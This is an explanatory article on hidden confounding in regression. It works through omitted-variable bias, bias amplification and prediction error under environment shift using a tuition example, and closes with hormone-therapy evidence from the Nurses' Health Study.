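# Hidden confounding in regression: why a fit that predicts well can fail in a new environment

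## What a regression estimates, and what a hidden common cause is

Regression is a family of statistical methods for predicting one quantity, the outcome Y, from other quantities, the covariates X. Economists use it to relate wages to schooling, and doctors use it to relate recovery to dose. A neural network that outputs a price or a temperature is usually a regression model too.

Hidden confounding occurs when something unmeasured affects both the covariate and the outcome. The fitted curve then combines the effect of the covariate with the effect of the unmeasured cause. It can predict very well for cases like those in the data, yet fail badly in another country, in another decade or after a change of policy. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Trygve Haavelmo (1944) described close relationships between economic variables that hold for one period and break down in the next.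 *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) starts from much the same observation about prediction models and the conditions they were trained under.

### Least squares and the conditional expectation

Most regressions use least squares. The analyst picks a type of curve, straight or flexible, and the method finds the curve of that type with the smallest sum of squared differences between predicted and actual outcomes. With enough cases and a curve that can take any shape, the result approaches the conditional expectation, E[Y|X], which is the average outcome among cases observed with a given covariate value. *Making Regression Make Sense*, a textbook chapter for economists, plots this average for log weekly wages at each number of years of schooling, using white men in their forties in the 1980 US census. Each additional year of schooling goes with about 10 percent higher average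 earnings.

This average is the best prediction in squared error, and the proof is short. Let m(X) be any rival rule for predicting Y from X. Split its error into two pieces, Y − E[Y|X] and E[Y|X] − m(X), then square the sum and average over the population:

E[(Y − m(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − m(X))²]

The cross term drops out because, at any given X, Y scatters around its average with mean zero, so the scatter is uncorrelated with every function of X. The first remaining term does not involve m, and the second is zero only when m(X) equals E[Y|X]. So no rule that uses X alone can predict better than E[Y|X]. This holds even if E[Y|X] is not a straight line, in which case a straight-line fit gives the best straight-line approximation to it, and even if X does not cause Y.

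The result holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, because the proof averages over that one population. The standard check on a model, predicting a randomly held-back part of the data, also uses only that population. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, splits the expected error at a new case into the natural variance of Y, the squared bias from choosing the wrong form of curve, and the variance from estimating the curve on a finite sample. Hidden confounding has no separate term in this split, and a confounded fit can have a good form, a huge sample and an excellent score on held-back data.

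### Seeing a value and setting it

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather raises both. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use this example to separate conditioning from intervening. Conditioning on low ice cream sales means looking only at the days when sales happened to be low, without changing anything. Those days have less crime because they tend to be cooler. Intervening means making sales low, for example by closing every ice cream shop. Sales then no longer depend on the weather, and crime does not change. In their notation, P(Y|X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y|do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y if someone set X to x for everybody.

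The structural function belongs to the world of setting. Write

Y = f(X) + e, with E[e] = 0

where f(X) is the part of the outcome that the covariate produces and e collects everything else that acts on Y. What makes the equation structural is that it still holds, with the same f and the same spread of e, after someone sets X from outside. So f(x) is the average outcome if everyone's covariate were set to x.

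On paper this looks just like an ordinary regression equation, which also has a curve plus a leftover. The leftovers are different things, though. In the regression version the analyst gets the leftover by subtracting E[Y|X] from Y, so it averages zero at every value of X by construction. In the structural version e is made of actual causes (talent, luck, family money), and whether those average zero at every value of X is a fact about the world. Taking averages at X = x gives the relation that Muandet, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Dual Instrumental Variable Regression*, use to state the problem:

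E[Y|X = x] = f(x) + E[e|X = x]

If the last term is zero everywhere, least squares estimates f, and seeing and setting X agree. If the term varies with x, they disagree. When a hidden common cause is responsible, the term is the confounding bias, and its size depends on how strongly the hidden cause affects X and Y. A regression of Y on X that ignores this problem, called the naive fit, estimates E[Y|X], the left-hand side of the equation. More data from the same source bring the fit closer to E[Y|X] but no closer to f.

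Researchers have long disagreed about this point. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces the dispute to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo, which showed that in a pair of equations y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂, the term ax is not the conditional expectation of y given x. The two differed because y also affected x, but a hidden common cause has the same effect. Haavelmo interpreted a by imagining a government that planned to hold x at some level, having previously only observed it. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger still had to defend reading ax as the expected value of y "if x were fixed" against the statistician Nanny Wermuth, who objected that a has no such meaning because ax differs from E[Y|X = x]. Pearl concludes that each was correct in their own terms, because a structural coefficient is not a property of the joint distribution of the observed data,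 and Wermuth accepted only meanings defined by that distribution.

Setting X must also not change the system in any other way, which Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call the assumption of no side effects. In their example, a patient forced to take a drug despite a religious objection may recover differently from one who was simply assigned it. Real policies often have side effects. If a government lengthens schooling and employers respond by raising the qualifications they ask for, f alone does not give the result, and the model must include the side effect.

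### Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder, H, is an unmeasured variable that affects both the covariate X and the outcome Y. In the schooling example of Muandet and colleagues, H is socioeconomic status, which affects both how long people stay in education and how much they earn. An unmeasured cause of Y that is unrelated to X only adds scatter, and one that affects Y only through X does not cause confounding.

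If the common cause has been measured, an analyst can adjust for it. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell use invented records of 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. About 78 percent of the takers recovered, compared with about 83 percent of the others, so the drug looks harmful. Yet men recovered more often on the drug than off it (93 percent against 87), and so did women (73 against 69). The overall comparison is misleading because women recovered less often than men with or without the drug, and most of the takers were women. Averaging the rates for men and women, weighted by their shares of all 700 patients, gives a recovery rate of 83.2 percent if everyone took the drug and 78.2 percent if nobody did, so the drug now looks beneficial. This adjustment requires data on each patient's sex. Without that data, sex would be a hidden confounder, and the analyst would have only the misleading comparison.

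A variable can be correlated with both X and Y without being a confounder. As Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics*, this is true of a variable on the causal path from X to Y. For example, skills learned at school go with more schooling and with higher pay, but they are how schooling raises pay, so subtracting their influence would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to estimate. Correlations alone cannot distinguish such a variable from a confounder. Pearl concludes more generally that every causal claim from passive data relies on some causal assumption that those data cannot test. Deciding whether to trust a fit therefore requires some knowledge of how the data came about, however large the dataset.

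### Environments

An environment is a place, period, institution or policy under which one fixed mechanism generates the data. Examples include the ten countries in a dataset or successive blocks of time in an economic series (Bühlmann, 2018, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*), and hospitals (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023, *Boosted Control Functions*). The environments that matter for a prediction usually include many that nobody has observed, such as countries outside the dataset or next year's economy.

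Two environments can differ in the distribution of the covariate, in the average outcome at a given covariate value, or in both. Without a hidden confounder, a change in who gets how much X leaves E[Y|X] unchanged, but with one it can change E[Y|X] too. Suppose university becomes free. Before, a degree was a sign of a well-off family, and part of the graduates' higher pay came from that background. Afterwards more graduates come from poor families, so a degree is a weaker sign of a well-off background. The average pay of people with a degree therefore changes, even though the effects of schooling and family background on pay stay the same. In the model of Gnecco and colleagues, f and the distribution of the hidden influences stay fixed, and an outside variable that affects X is enough to change the relation between X and Y. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) likewise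 lets only the covariates' distribution differ between training and test data, and in its illustration the least squares predictions miss the target completely.

A confounding shift is any change between environments in the hidden confounder's distribution, its effect on Y, or its link with X. Making university free changes its link with X. If the labour market stopped rewarding family connections, the confounder's effect on Y would change.

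### Three questions to keep apart

In an airline's records, ticket sales and prices rise together because both go up during the holidays. *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show why predicting and acting require different functions. An analyst who has these records, but no column for the season, might want any of three things.

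If the task is to predict how many tickets will sell given today's price on this route, the conditional expectation is the right tool. A high price is a sign of holidays, when more people buy tickets, and the analyst can safely use that association as long as the airline keeps setting prices as it always has.

Another is to work out the effect of changing X, such as what happens to sales if the airline raises the price, and this requires f. The naive fit would wrongly suggest that raising the price increases sales. The airline can go from predicting sales to acting on the predictions without noticing. Once it sets prices by the fitted curve, prices no longer follow the holidays as they did before, and the curve describes the airline's old pricing practice.

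Neither function is right by default for predicting on a different route, such as one to a business city where the holidays matter less. The conditional expectation from the old route reflects that route's holidays. The structural function leaves them out, which makes it safe against large changes in how prices are set, but it also discards whatever the price still reveals about demand. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, prove a version of this safety claim for linear models: the causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case error when interventions on the covariates can be arbitrarily strong. They also give an example in which the hidden confounder itself shifts and the causal coefficient predicts worse than least squares throughout.

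Researchers often confuse these questions in published work. Shmueli reports that researchers in many fields assume a model that explains well must also predict well, and seldom check. She and a co-author searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information systems journals. They found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, and in seven of those the researchers had done proper predictive modelling or testing.

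### The tuition example

A small model with known equations illustrates this. Its equations come from an example in Rothenhäusler and colleagues, with k in place of their number 2. The story about tuition is an illustration added here, and its numbers don't come from a real school system.

Children in a school system receive X hours of private tuition and later score Y on a test. Family background, H, which nobody has recorded, affects both X and Y. More advantaged families buy more tuition, and their children also do better on the test for other reasons, such as books at home and help with homework. The system also runs a lottery for free tuition, A, decided by a fair coin toss.

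X = A + H + v

Y = X + kH + w

| Symbol | In the story | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | lottery for free tuition | +1 for winners, −1 for losers, equal chances |
| H | family background, unrecorded | standard normal |
| v | everything else that affects hours | standard normal |
| w | everything else that affects the score | standard normal |
| k | effect of family background on the score, apart from tuition | 2 |

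A standard normal variable follows the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A, H, v and w are independent. Hours and scores are centred at zero, so a negative X means less tuition than average.

The structural function is f(X) = X. Its slope is 1, so one more unit of tuition, with nothing else changed, raises a child's score by one unit on average. The structural error e is kH + w. H also appears in the equation for X, since children with a lot of tuition tend to come from better-placed families, so the average error among children with the same hours of tuition is not always zero. The lottery changes X, is unrelated to H, and affects the score only through tuition. This makes it an instrument, a variable that can help to recover f. The curve E[Y|X] bends slightly in this model because the lottery has only two results, and a straight-line fit approximates it.

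A second school system might differ from this one in several ways. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider replacing the coin toss with a fixed value of 1.8 for everyone, as if every child received the same generous allowance instead of entering a lottery. This changes the hours of tuition but not k. But k may also differ between school systems. It is smaller where schools lend out books and supervise homework, because a child's family then matters less for the test. At k = 0, family background still affects how much tuition a child gets, but it affects the score only through tuition, so there is no longer any confounding.

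## Working out how far the fit is off

Least squares overstates the value of tuition in the example above. The true slope is 1 and the fitted slope is about 1.67. The extra 0.67 comes from family background, and a short formula gives the size of such an error in any linear model.

### The omitted-variable formula

With unlimited data, the slope of the least squares line is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), the covariance of covariate and outcome divided by the variance of the covariate. Let the outcome equation be Y = bX + kH + w, where b is the structural slope and w is unrelated to X. Substituting this for Y gives

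Cov(X, Y) = b Var(X) + k Cov(X, H)

and dividing by Var(X) gives

fitted slope = b + k Cov(X, H)/Var(X)

The second term is the confounding bias in the slope. Its first factor, k, is the effect of the hidden confounder H on the outcome. Its second factor, Cov(X, H)/Var(X), is the slope an analyst would get by regressing H on X if H were recorded. In the tuition example, Var(X) is 3, because A, H and v each contribute 1, and Cov(X, H) is 1. So a child with one more unit of tuition has, on average, a third of a unit more family advantage. Each unit of advantage adds 2 points, so the fitted slope is 1 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.67.

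The second factor is the slope from regressing family background on tuition. It is easy to use the reverse slope by mistake, which is one because each unit of family background raises tuition by one unit. The correct slope also depends on how much tuition, X, varies for other reasons. If the lottery moved tuition by three units instead of one, Var(X) would be 11 and the bias would be only 0.18, even though family background had the same influence as before.

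*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) dates a special case of this result to Fisher in 1925 and the general version to Cochran in 1938. Some statisticians call it Cochran's formula, and economists call it the omitted-variable bias formula. It compares a long regression, which includes H, with a short one, which leaves H out. The identity holds exactly within any sample, so an analyst can drop a recorded variable and see the slope change by the predicted amount. When the covariate is a treatment that people either get or don't, the second factor is the difference in average H between the two groups. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives it as the difference that remains after adjusting for the measured covariates.

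The bias is zero if either factor is zero, so a hidden variable that affects only X or only Y does not bias the slope. Otherwise, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out, the sign of the bias is the product of the two factors' signs. People who cannot measure H can often guess both signs. In the tuition example both are positive, so the naive fit overstates the effect. If schools instead directed tuition to disadvantaged children, so that X = A − H + v, the fitted slope would be 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. With k = 4 it would be −0.33, and tuition would appear to lower scores.

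If there are several hidden confounders, each contributes a term of this kind, and the terms add up. They can cancel, so a guess about the overall sign is only as reliable as the assumption that no strong confounder works in the opposite direction.

The formula does not include the number of cases, so adding more does not reduce the bias. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, calls this a bias of identification rather than estimation. In the tuition example, a typical 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1.45 to 1.88 with 100 children and from about 1.65 to 1.69 with 10,000, with both centred on the wrong slope.

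### When the bias is a curve

Outside linear models, a single slope no longer describes the bias. The general relation is E[Y|X = x] = f(x) + E[e|X = x], where the last term is the bias at x. The bias can have any shape, and the fitted curve includes it even when f has no such shape.

Suppose tuition does nothing at all. Half the children have parents who help with homework (H = 1), the other half do not (H = 0), and this help adds 10 points to the score. Hours of tuition follow a bell curve with variance 1 in both groups, centred at +1 for the children who get help and at −1 for the rest. The structural function is flat: the average score would be 5 at any number of hours set from outside. But H = 1 becomes likelier as x grows. By Bayes' rule its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and therefore

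E[Y|X = x] = 10/(1 + e^(−2x))

This is an S-shaped curve, with values of about 0.2 at x = −2, 5 at x = 0 and 9.8 at x = 2. Its shape comes entirely from the probability that a parent helps, but an analyst could easily read it as showing that tuition has no benefit at first, then brings rapid gains, then diminishing returns. A straight line through the same data would have a slope of 2.5. A neural network would fit the S more closely than the line does, but it would get the analyst no closer to the true effect of tuition, which is zero.

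The hidden confounder may also matter more at some values of X than at others. Pearl writes this as Y = f(X) + H g(X) plus noise, where g(x) is the strength of H's effect at X = x. The fit then tends to f(x) + g(x) E[H|X = x]. If g(x) and E[H|X = x] both rise in a straight line, the bias is a parabola, and a covariate with a constant effect will seem to have increasing returns.

Because e averages zero over the whole population, the bias does too. The S-curve is too low for children with little tuition and too high for those with a lot, but its average prediction exactly equals the average score, so comparing the two averages won't reveal the bias.

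### Why the biased fit looks better

On the school system's own data, the fitted slope of 1.67 predicts scores better than the true slope of 1. Predicting each score with the true slope leaves an error of 2H + w, whose mean square is 4 + 1 = 5. The fitted slope has a mean squared error of only 3.67 because hours of tuition are correlated with family background, so the fitted slope captures part of the effect of background on scores.

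The gap follows from the formula for splitting squared error in the previous section. If we take f as the rival rule, the extra error from using it is the average squared confounding bias. For a straight line, this is the squared bias in the slope times Var(X), which here is (2/3)² × 3 = 1.33. So the stronger the confounding, the more clearly the data seem to count against the structural function. Rothenhäusler and colleagues state the inequality for linear models in general and note that the difference can be large. They compare the problem to overfitting, but of a kind that remains even with data on the whole population.

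The wrong slope also has the lower mean squared error on held-out data from the same school system, again about 3.67 compared with 5. Cross-validation repeats this comparison on different splits, so an analyst who uses either method to choose between the two slopes will keep the confounded one.

A better validation score would not solve this. If the lottery's prizes followed a bell curve with the same variance, hours and scores would have a joint normal distribution. A second school system with no confounding, where each unit of tuition raises scores by 1.67 points and unrelated noise has variance 3.67, would then produce exactly the same distribution. Any validation score computed from these two variables alone would therefore be the same for both systems, although the bias is 0.67 in the first and zero in the second.

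### Which covariates to adjust for

The obvious remedy is to measure more covariates. When a covariate is added to a linear regression, the coefficient on X is estimated from only the part of X that the covariate does not predict, and the omitted-variable formula then applies to that part. Adding the covariate reduces the bias only if it shrinks that part's covariance with H by a larger proportion than it shrinks its variance.

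If the analyst records H and adjusts for it, the leftover part of X is A + v, which has no covariance with H, so the slope is 1. If the analyst adjusts for the lottery result A instead, the leftover part is H + v. Its covariance with H is still 1, because the lottery is unrelated to family background, but removing A reduces the variance from 3 to 2. The bias therefore rises from 2 × 1/3 to 2 × 1/2, and the slope rises from 1.67 to 2.

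The table adds a third candidate, a noisy measure of family background such as reported income, modelled as H plus an independent error of variance 1.

| Regression of the score on | Slope for tuition (true value 1) | Mean squared error, same school system |
|---|---|---|
| tuition alone | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| tuition and lottery result | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| tuition and reported income | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| tuition, lottery result and reported income | 1.67 | 2.33 |
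| tuition and true family background | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth row shows the regression of an analyst who doesn't have H and controls for everything available. Its slope is exactly as wrong as with no controls, because controlling for the lottery adds back the bias that controlling for reported income removed. Yet it predicts better than the first three regressions. Given enough data, adding every covariate is sensible for predicting scores in the same school system, and it will lower the validation error. But an analyst who chooses covariates by validation error will get the wrong set for estimating the effect of tuition.

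### Bias amplification

Adjusting for a variable like the lottery increases any existing bias, an effect known as bias amplification. Pearl credits its discovery to Bhattacharya and Vogt in 2007 and, independently, to Wooldridge in 2009. In a linear model, adjusting for an instrument multiplies the existing bias by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance of X that the instrument explains. The lottery explains a third of the variance in tuition, so the factor is 1.5. If there is no existing bias, the adjustment only makes the estimate less precise.

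If one child has more tuition (X) than another, part of the gap comes from luck when their lottery results can differ, but when both won, more of it must come from their families. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, explain that the data resemble a randomised trial more closely when the analyst leaves in the random part of the variation. Dropping the lottery's losers from the sample has the same effect as adjusting for the lottery, and again gives a slope of 2. Epidemiologists face the same choice when they consider excluding people who could never have had the exposure. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* warns that if the reason they could not have had it is an instrument, excluding them can amplify any remaining confounding.

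The effect can be large in real data. In *Bias Amplification and Bias Unmasking*, Middleton, Scott and colleagues (2016) reused data on 463,489 people from an American experiment in which campaigners randomly assigned people to receive a recorded phone call urging them to vote. Some people assigned a call were not reached, and those who were reached differed from the rest. For example, they were less likely to have died or moved. The researchers regressed turnout in the 2004 general election on whether a call reached the person in 2006. A call cannot affect an earlier election, so the true effect was zero and any other estimate was bias. The simple regression gave 0.138, a spurious gain of about 14 percentage points. Adjusting for random assignment, the instrument, raised the estimate to 0.478. Controlling for turnout in other past elections reduced the estimates to 0.017 without the instrument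 and 0.077 with it, so including the instrument still made the bias several times larger.

A more common danger than knowingly controlling for a lottery is controlling for a variable that strongly affects X and also has some effect of its own on Y, which makes it a genuine confounder. Pearl derives the condition under which adjusting for such a variable reduces the bias. In the tuition example, suppose that winning the lottery also encourages children, adding a points to winners' scores and taking a points from losers' scores. The naive slope becomes 1.67 + a/3, and the adjusted slope is still 2. For positive a, adjusting helps only if a is more than 1, which means the encouragement must affect scores more than the tuition the lottery pays for. Pearl advises choosing covariates for their importance to the outcome, because the best predictors of X also amplify bias the most. *Causal Simulation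 Experiments* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about automatic methods that pick covariates for their strong association with the treatment.

Researchers disagree about how much bias amplification matters in ordinary work. *Simulation Experiments as a Causal Problem* (2023) reports that theoretical analyses found potentially severe amplification even from confounders, while the only large simulation study found little except with pure instruments. In *Myers et al respond understanding bias amplification*, Myers and colleagues reply to Pearl that electronic datasets can have hundreds or thousands of variables, many of which may be proxies for true confounders, so discarding them could do more harm than amplification does. Middleton and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. When they added an indicator for each voting precinct, a routine step that many researchers think harmless,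 the spurious effect on 2004 turnout rose from 0.138 to 0.272. However, everyone in 1,597 of the precincts had the same random assignment, so the indicators partly stood in for the instrument.

Adjusting for an instrument amplifies bias less reliably outside linear models. Ding and colleagues prove that amplification occurs for yes-or-no treatments when the instrument and the confounder both make treatment more likely, the confounder also raises the outcome, and the two do not interact in certain ways. They also construct exceptions. Pearl gives nonlinear cases in which adjusting for an instrument reduces the bias, and others in which it creates bias where there was none.

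### Why "control for everything" is not a safe rule

Many statisticians have recommended adjusting for every covariate measured before the treatment. Ding and colleagues quote Paul Rosenbaum, who saw "little or no reason to avoid adjustment for a true covariate". The argument is that randomised experiments balance all such covariates, so observational studies should try to do the same. But randomisation also balances unmeasured covariates, which adjustment cannot do, and adjusting for an instrument amplifies the remaining imbalance in H.

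A second exception can arise without any initial confounding. Suppose ambitious parents buy more tuition, talented children score higher, and ambition and talent are unrelated. The naive slope is then correct. Now suppose a summer school admits only children who have either ambitious parents or talent. Among those who attended, the children without ambitious parents must be talented, so within this group more tuition goes with less talent. Adjusting for attendance therefore creates a bias, even though attendance came before the tuition and affects neither tuition nor scores. This pattern is called M-bias, after the shape of its diagram. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) includes it in a catalogue of 17 small causal models, along with other bad controls such as variables that lie between X and Y and variables that Y affects. Middleton and colleagues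 regard M-bias as a lesser worry in practice, because earlier studies found that it tends to be small.

Adding a good control can make an estimate worse if it removes a bias that was offsetting another. Middleton and colleagues tested whether reserving village council presidencies in India for disadvantaged groups had changed spending in the year before the reservation, when the true effect was again zero. For water infrastructure, the simple estimate was close to zero, at 0.3 thousand rupees, but adding district indicators moved it to −10.2 thousand. Amplification accounted for only about a tenth of the change. Differences between districts had been producing a bias of about +9 thousand and an unmeasured confounder a bias of about −9 thousand, and the adjustment removed only the first. The researchers call this bias unmasking. It can't be predicted from the data because it depends on the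 size of the bias that remains.

Adjusting for a proxy for H usually reduces the bias, as reported income does in the table, but the remaining bias can still be substantial. Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) give a formula for it in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*. The remaining bias is the product of k, the variance of the proxy's error, and the ratio of the slope of X on the proxy to the variance of X that the proxy leaves unexplained. For reported income this is 2 × 1 × 0.5/2.5 = 0.4. The ratio is observable, and when it is large, an imperfect proxy may leave a lot of confounding. Dalal and colleagues apply this to smoking, which has become more concentrated among poorer people in the United States. In the early 1970s, a model using age, race, education and poverty could rank a random male smoker as more likely to smoke than a random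 male non-smoker 61 percent of the time. By 2015–16 it could do so about 70 percent of the time. They conclude that estimates of smoking's effect on lung cancer are more exposed to hidden confounding when they use recent data than when they use the old data. They also cite hormone replacement therapy, which early observational studies linked to less heart disease. Women who took it differed from others in measured aspects of lifestyle, and experiments later overturned the finding.

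VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, offers a rule for people who know roughly what causes what but cannot draw the full diagram. The rule is to adjust for every variable that causes X, Y, or both, leave out any known instrument, and add proxies for unmeasured common causes. It keeps more variables than Pearl's advice does, because it retains a strong cause of X unless the analyst knows that it affects Y only through X. VanderWeele expects such knowledge to be rare. Analysts can seldom get it from the data because, as Pearl notes, when H is hidden and X is continuous, any data that fit a model with a pure instrument also fit one in which the same variable affects Y directly. In the tuition example, the analyst knows that the lottery is an instrument because a coin toss decides it and winning brings nothing except tuition. Applying the rule, the analyst would adjust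 for reported income, leave out the lottery, and get a slope of 1.4.

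## Working out the prediction error in a new environment

The confounded slope of 1.67 predicts better than the true slope of 1 in the school system that supplied the data. Whether it also predicts better in a second school system depends on how much of the bias is present there too.

### The error each predictor adds

Suppose the structural function f is the same in both environments, and write b_old(x) and b_new(x) for the confounding bias at x in each. With unlimited data, the old fit predicts f(x) + b_old(x). In the new environment the best prediction is f(x) + b_new(x), and any other rule adds its average squared distance from it. For the old fit, f cancels out of the distance:

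extra error of the old fit = E[(b_old(X) − b_new(X))²]

The structural function leaves out the bias altogether, so its distance from the best prediction is the whole of the new bias:

extra error of the structural function = E[b_new(X)²]

Both averages are over the covariate values in the new environment, so a bias at values of X that were rare in the old data matters a great deal if those values are common there.

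The old fit loses accuracy only when the bias changes, while the structural function f loses accuracy whenever the new environment has any bias, even the same bias as before. The new bias can also include a constant. The structural error e averages zero in the old environment, but it may average more than zero in a richer school system, which would make scores higher on average than f predicts.

### The one-half rule

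With one covariate and a bias that is a straight line through zero, the comparison becomes very simple. Let the old bias be cx and the new bias rcx, where r is the share of the old bias that remains. The extra errors are

old fit: (1 − r)² c² E[X²]

structural function: r² c² E[X²]

The factor c² E[X²] appears in both expressions, so the structural function predicts better exactly when r² is smaller than (1 − r)². This happens when r is below one half, meaning that less than half of the old bias remains in the same direction. If the bias has reversed, r is negative, so the structural function still predicts better. If the bias has grown, r is above 1, and the old fit predicts better however large the bias becomes, because it includes at least part of that bias.

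An analyst can apply this rule without knowing the size of the bias, which can't be determined from the data. The analyst only needs to judge whether most of the hidden cause's influence will persist. The gap between the two errors is (1 − 2r) c² E[X²], so the choice of predictor matters more when the bias is large and makes little difference when c is small.

The same rule holds when the biases are nonlinear or include a constant, with r replaced by E[b_old(X) b_new(X)]/E[b_old(X)²], where the expectations are taken over the new environment's covariate values. This ratio is the slope from regressing the new bias on the old one without an intercept.

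### The tuition example after a shift

The table gives mean squared errors in a second school system for the slope fitted in the first system and for the structural slope. The middle column gives the lowest mean squared error possible there with any straight line.

| Second school system | Bias in the slope there | Best straight line | Old fit (slope 1.67) | Structural slope (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
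| Unchanged, k = 2 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 5 |
| k = 1 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |
| k = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |
| k = −2 | −0.67 | 3.67 | 9 | 5 |
| X randomised with its variance kept, k = 2 | 0 | 5 | 6.33 | 5 |
| Mean of H raised by 1, k = 2 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 9 |

If nothing changes, the old fit is the best line, and using the structural slope instead adds 1.33 to the prediction error. At k = 1, family background has half its former effect on scores, exactly half the bias remains, and the two predictors have the same prediction error.

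At k = 0 there is no confounding, so the line with the structural slope predicts best. The old fit's error has fallen from 3.67 to 2.33, even though it is now more than twice the lowest achievable error. Scores are easier to predict because family background no longer adds variation to them. Someone who monitored only the raw error would conclude that the fit had improved in the new environment. To see the problem, they would have to compare the old fit's error with that of a line fitted to the new system's scores.

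A value of k = −2 could arise if schools gave disadvantaged children so much extra help that they outscored others with the same tuition. The old fit adds 0.67 points for each unit of tuition when it should subtract 0.67. It is off by twice as much as the structural slope, so its extra error is four times as large, 5.33 compared with 1.33.

In the randomised row, an official assigns hours of tuition at random, with the same spread as before. Family background still affects scores just as strongly, but hours are no longer related to it, so no prediction from hours can have an error below 5. The old fit's predictions still assume that a child with many hours comes from an advantaged family. The airline that sets its prices by its own fitted curve has the same problem.

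In the last row, by contrast, the biased fit predicts better than the structural function. Every family is one unit better off, and nothing else has changed. Parents buy one more unit of tuition on average, and the average score rises by three points, one through the tuition and two through family background directly. The structural slope predicts only the one-point rise from tuition. The old fit predicts a rise of 1.67 points because its slope includes part of the effect of family background, and here the extra tuition does reflect greater family advantage. The structural function is as true as before, but its error is 9, compared with 5.44 for the biased fit.

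The old fit has a smaller error than the structural slope however far the mean of H shifts. If the mean moves by δ in either direction, the errors are 5 + 4δ² for the structural slope and 3.67 + 1.78δ² for the old fit. With a sample of new scores, the analyst could correct the average of both predictors, which would return the errors to 5 and 3.67.

Changes to tuition alone can also make either predictor the more accurate one. If a policy replaces the lottery with a fixed allowance a for every child, the structural slope's error is 5 whatever the allowance, and the old fit's is 3.22 + 0.44a². At the allowance of 1.8 that Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider, the old fit still has the lower error, at 4.66. Above an allowance of 2, its error is higher than the structural slope's and grows without limit as the allowance increases. Worst-case arguments for the structural function rely on this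 case.

### Pooling environments can reverse a slope

Pooling data from several environments can produce a slope with the wrong sign if the environments differ in their average H, so an analyst can't rely on pooling to average the confounding away.

In the version of the example where schools direct tuition to disadvantaged children, X = A − H + v. With k = 2, the fitted slope within any one school system is 0.33, which is too low but still positive. Suppose we pool three systems of equal size whose average family backgrounds are −3, 0 and 3. Pupils in the poorest system get three units more tuition on average than those in the middle one, but score three points lower. The middle and richest systems differ by the same amounts, so the slope across the three system averages is −1. Two thirds of the variance in pooled tuition lies between the systems, so the pooled slope is two thirds of −1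 plus one third of 0.33, or −0.56. The pooled fit makes tuition appear harmful, although it helps every child.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a trend that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The drug that looked harmful until the analyst separated men from women is another example. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) produces the reversal in a simulation where only the mean of the hidden confounder differs between environments. The outcome rises with X in each environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards. Three existing methods designed for prediction in new environments behaved similarly.

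When Reddy and colleagues added summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, the regression recovered the upward slope. These statistics are a rough proxy for the environment's average H. In the tuition example, adding each system's average tuition would bring the slope back to 0.33 but not to 1, because it would remove the confounding between systems but not within them.

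The pooled line's reversed slope is useless for deciding whether to offer tuition, and it predicts poorly inside the middle system, where its mean squared error is 6.04 compared with 5 for the structural slope. But it predicts much better than the structural slope in a fourth system with an average family background of 6. Pupils there get six units less tuition than those in the middle system and score six points higher. The pooled line predicts an average of 3.33 and the structural slope predicts −6, so their mean squared errors are about 13 and 149. The pooled line does better because it reflects how rich and poor systems differ, and the fourth system differs from the others in the same way.

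### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1990s more than one in four American women took estrogen, alone or with the hormone progestin. They and their doctors assumed it would prevent heart disease as well as treat the symptoms of menopause, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). Part of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which has sent questionnaires to a large group of American nurses since 1976.

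In *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention*, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000) followed 70,533 of these women after menopause, for up to 20 years. Adjusting only for age, they found that current users of hormones had 0.54 times as many heart attacks and coronary deaths as women who had never used them. Adjusting for weight, smoking and other risk factors raised the ratio to 0.61, and adding diet, exercise, vitamins and aspirin raised it to 0.64. For women on estrogen plus progestin, the ratio with the main adjustments was also 0.64, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.85.

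The researchers thought hidden confounding was an unlikely explanation because all the women were nurses with medical knowledge and access to care, users and non-users had similar habits, and narrower samples, such as women who saw a doctor regularly, gave almost the same result. From the association, they calculated that if 100,000 women aged 55 to 59 took the combined therapy, there would be 21 fewer cases of heart disease and stroke a year. This forecast is about setting X, so it is right only if the adjusted comparison is free of confounding.

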